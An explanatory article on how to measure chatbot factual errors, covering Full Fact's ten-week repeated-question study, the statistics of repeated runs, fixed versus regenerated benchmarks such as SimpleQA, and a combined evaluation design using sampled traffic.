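Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has spent ten weeks asking leading chatbots the same questions every day. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, is the project's first report. Full Fact's staff read the repeated answers to 22 questions, from simple facts to disputed topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They scored the answers for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance on political questions. A chatbot is consistent if it gives "materially the same answer" over time and when people phrase the question differently.

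Many answers were accurate and reliable, and none repeated the core misinformation around the more sensitive political questions. Answers were clearly inconsistent in a handful of cases, and in one of these a model stopped giving a coherent answer at all. Some mistakes depended more on the question than on the day it was asked. Several models gave rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere, and some presented outdated figures as current.

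An outsider often can't tell why an answer changed. The model's output is partly random, a web search may return different pages, and the company may have updated the model. In an earlier trial, Full Fact used the developer interface because testers can't tell which version of a model people get in the companies' apps.

A small test run only once can give a misleading score even if inconsistency is uncommon. Suppose a chatbot has a 50% chance of error on four of 22 questions and never errs on the other 18. Its true error rate on the set is 9%, but the rate measured in a single run can range from 0% to 18%, with a one-in-16 chance of the chatbot making no errors.

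Asking every day for ten weeks would pin down the error rate on these 22 questions to within about one point, if the days were independent. It would tell us much less about other questions. If n randomly chosen questions are each asked k times, and hᵢ is the chance of an error on question i, the variance of the measured rate is approximately

(1/n) · [variance of the hᵢ + average of hᵢ(1 − hᵢ)/k].

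More repetition shrinks only the second term. In the example, 70 repetitions reduce the margin of error for similar questions from about 12 points to 8. No amount of repetition would reduce it much further, so Full Fact's staff would need more questions to get a much smaller margin.

A single run is usually enough to measure a model's average score on a large question set. Even if a model had a 50% chance of error on every SimpleQA question, its score on one run would rarely differ by more than 1.5 points from its average over many runs. But a single run is poor evidence about any one question. When Wei and colleagues asked models the same questions 100 times, the answers a model gave more often were more likely to be right. An answer that keeps changing is therefore a useful warning sign, although repetition won't expose the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues studied.

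### The case for keeping a set fixed

Comparisons between models are more precise when the models answer the same questions. Suppose that on 1,000 questions, model A alone is right on 90 and model B alone is right on 60. A leads by 3 points, with a margin of error of about 2.4 points. If the two models had answered different random sets of 1,000, with scores of 55% and 52%, the margin would be about 4.4 points and the lead could be chance. Each model would need about 3,300 questions to match the precision of the shared set. A regenerated set offers the same advantage if both models take it, but a developer can't give new questions to a model that is no longer available, while that model's old score on a fixed set is still useful.

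Rankings can also stay nearly the same after large changes to a test set. Haas and colleagues removed 77% of the questions in SimpleQA and tested 13 models on both versions. Their results imply that only two pairs of neighboring models changed places, and the rank correlation was 0.99. The smaller set is drawn from the larger one, so some agreement is inevitable. The result is still strong evidence that an imperfect set can put models in roughly the right order for the task it tests.

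Public items also let outsiders find mistakes. Haas and colleagues could count the Colombian municipalities because OpenAI had published the questions. Bang and colleagues found wrong reference answers in TruthfulQA, an older benchmark that they say has also lost its value because its questions are in training data. Publishing a benchmark thus helps people correct it but makes it easier for models to memorize. As a compromise, Google DeepMind published 3,513 examples from its FACTS benchmarks and kept others private. The data-science platform Kaggle holds the private items and runs the tests.

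Fixed sets also take little work to run. SimpleQA's questions and answers are short, and a language model grades them. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded answers and disagreed with two of the grades. Full Fact, by contrast, needed fact-checkers to annotate its repeated answers, even though it used only 22 questions.

A fixed set can also reveal a *regression*, where a new version of a model fails at something the old one could do. A developer can see which questions the new version gets wrong that the old one got right, and repeating those questions helps to rule out chance. If both versions answer each of 100 questions correctly 90% of the time, about nine will go from right to wrong between two single runs even though accuracy hasn't changed. Asking each question that went from right to wrong another ten times would separate most real regressions from chance.

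These advantages also depend on keeping the instructions and grading the same. On August 27, 2026, Epoch AI began telling models that SimpleQA Verified was a guessing game with no penalty for wrong answers. Without this instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 had declined to answer 82% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2% of the time, so the old scores partly measured willingness to guess. The new instruction reduced the average refusal rate from 15% to under 1% among the models Epoch AI retested. The test now measures recall better, but a wrong answer is hardly a hallucination when the tester asked for a guess. Epoch AI also had to retire the earlier scores, even though the questions were the same.

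### Which model is better, and how often it is wrong

Even a ranking from a fixed set of questions depends on the scoring rule. On SimpleQA Verified, Claude Opus 4 ranked ninth of 13 models by the share of all questions answered correctly, but second by the share of attempted questions answered correctly. It also answered the fewest questions wrong, 16% of the total, compared with 44% for the overall leader, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

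None of these error rates estimates prevalence, because the builders chose the questions for their difficulty. Each kind of test supports a different claim.

| Test | Claim it can support | Claim it can't support |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set | Model A recalls more of these facts than model B, or than last year's model | How often either model errs in use |
| Regenerated set | The same kind of comparison, without memorized questions, and the error rate on questions made by this recipe | The error rate on other kinds of request |
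| Repeated questions | How steady a chatbot's answers to these questions are | The error rate on questions nobody included |
| Random sample of traffic | Prevalence during the period sampled | A complete list of error types |

Comparing two models on randomly sampled traffic can be misleading if each model handles different users, because one may get easier requests. A developer can avoid this by giving both models the same sampled requests.

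### Combining the tests

A developer can combine several kinds of test instead of relying on one. The following design is an illustration for a company whose chatbot gives several million answers a month.

| Part | Size | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed core | 1,000 questions, asked three times of each new version | Change between versions on the same questions |
| Fresh random sample | 2,000 answers from each month's traffic | That month's prevalence |
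| Open category | Every sampled hallucination that fits no listed type, plus 200 user reports a month | Nothing by itself; reviewers use it to find new types |

The company keeps the core private and never adds to it, so that scores from different years remain comparable. The score applies only to the core, so the team shouldn't quote it as an error rate.

Suppose experts find 100 hallucinations in the month's random sample, a prevalence of 5%. If next month's rate is 6%, the difference could be due to chance, because the margin of error for the difference between two such months is about 1.4 points. Fresh samples also reveal more rare types over time, while rerunning the fixed core adds no new kinds of request. A type that affects one answer in 10,000 has an 18% chance of appearing in one month's sample and a 91% chance of appearing at least once in a year of monthly samples.

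The reviewers sort the 100 hallucinations into the types they already know and find that six don't fit. They read these six along with the user reports and discover that the chatbot sometimes gives the safety rules of the wrong country. If all six are this error, it affects about 0.3% of answers. If the reviewers had found it only among the user reports, they would know it occurs but not how often. Either way, they can write 20 questions that target it and put them in a separate regression set.

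The parts are also useful when their results differ. If a new version does better on the core but prevalence stays at 5%, it has probably improved on facts that the company's users seldom ask about. If the core score stays the same and prevalence rises, the likely causes are new kinds of request, a fault in the search tool or a change in the product. The team can look for the cause in the sampled answers.

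The random sample takes the most work because experts check it, while software can grade the core. At ten minutes an answer, checking 2,000 answers takes about 330 hours each month. A smaller company could check 500 answers in about 83 hours and accept a margin of error of 1.9 points. When the core becomes outdated, the company can write a new one and run several models on both to relate the new scores to the old.
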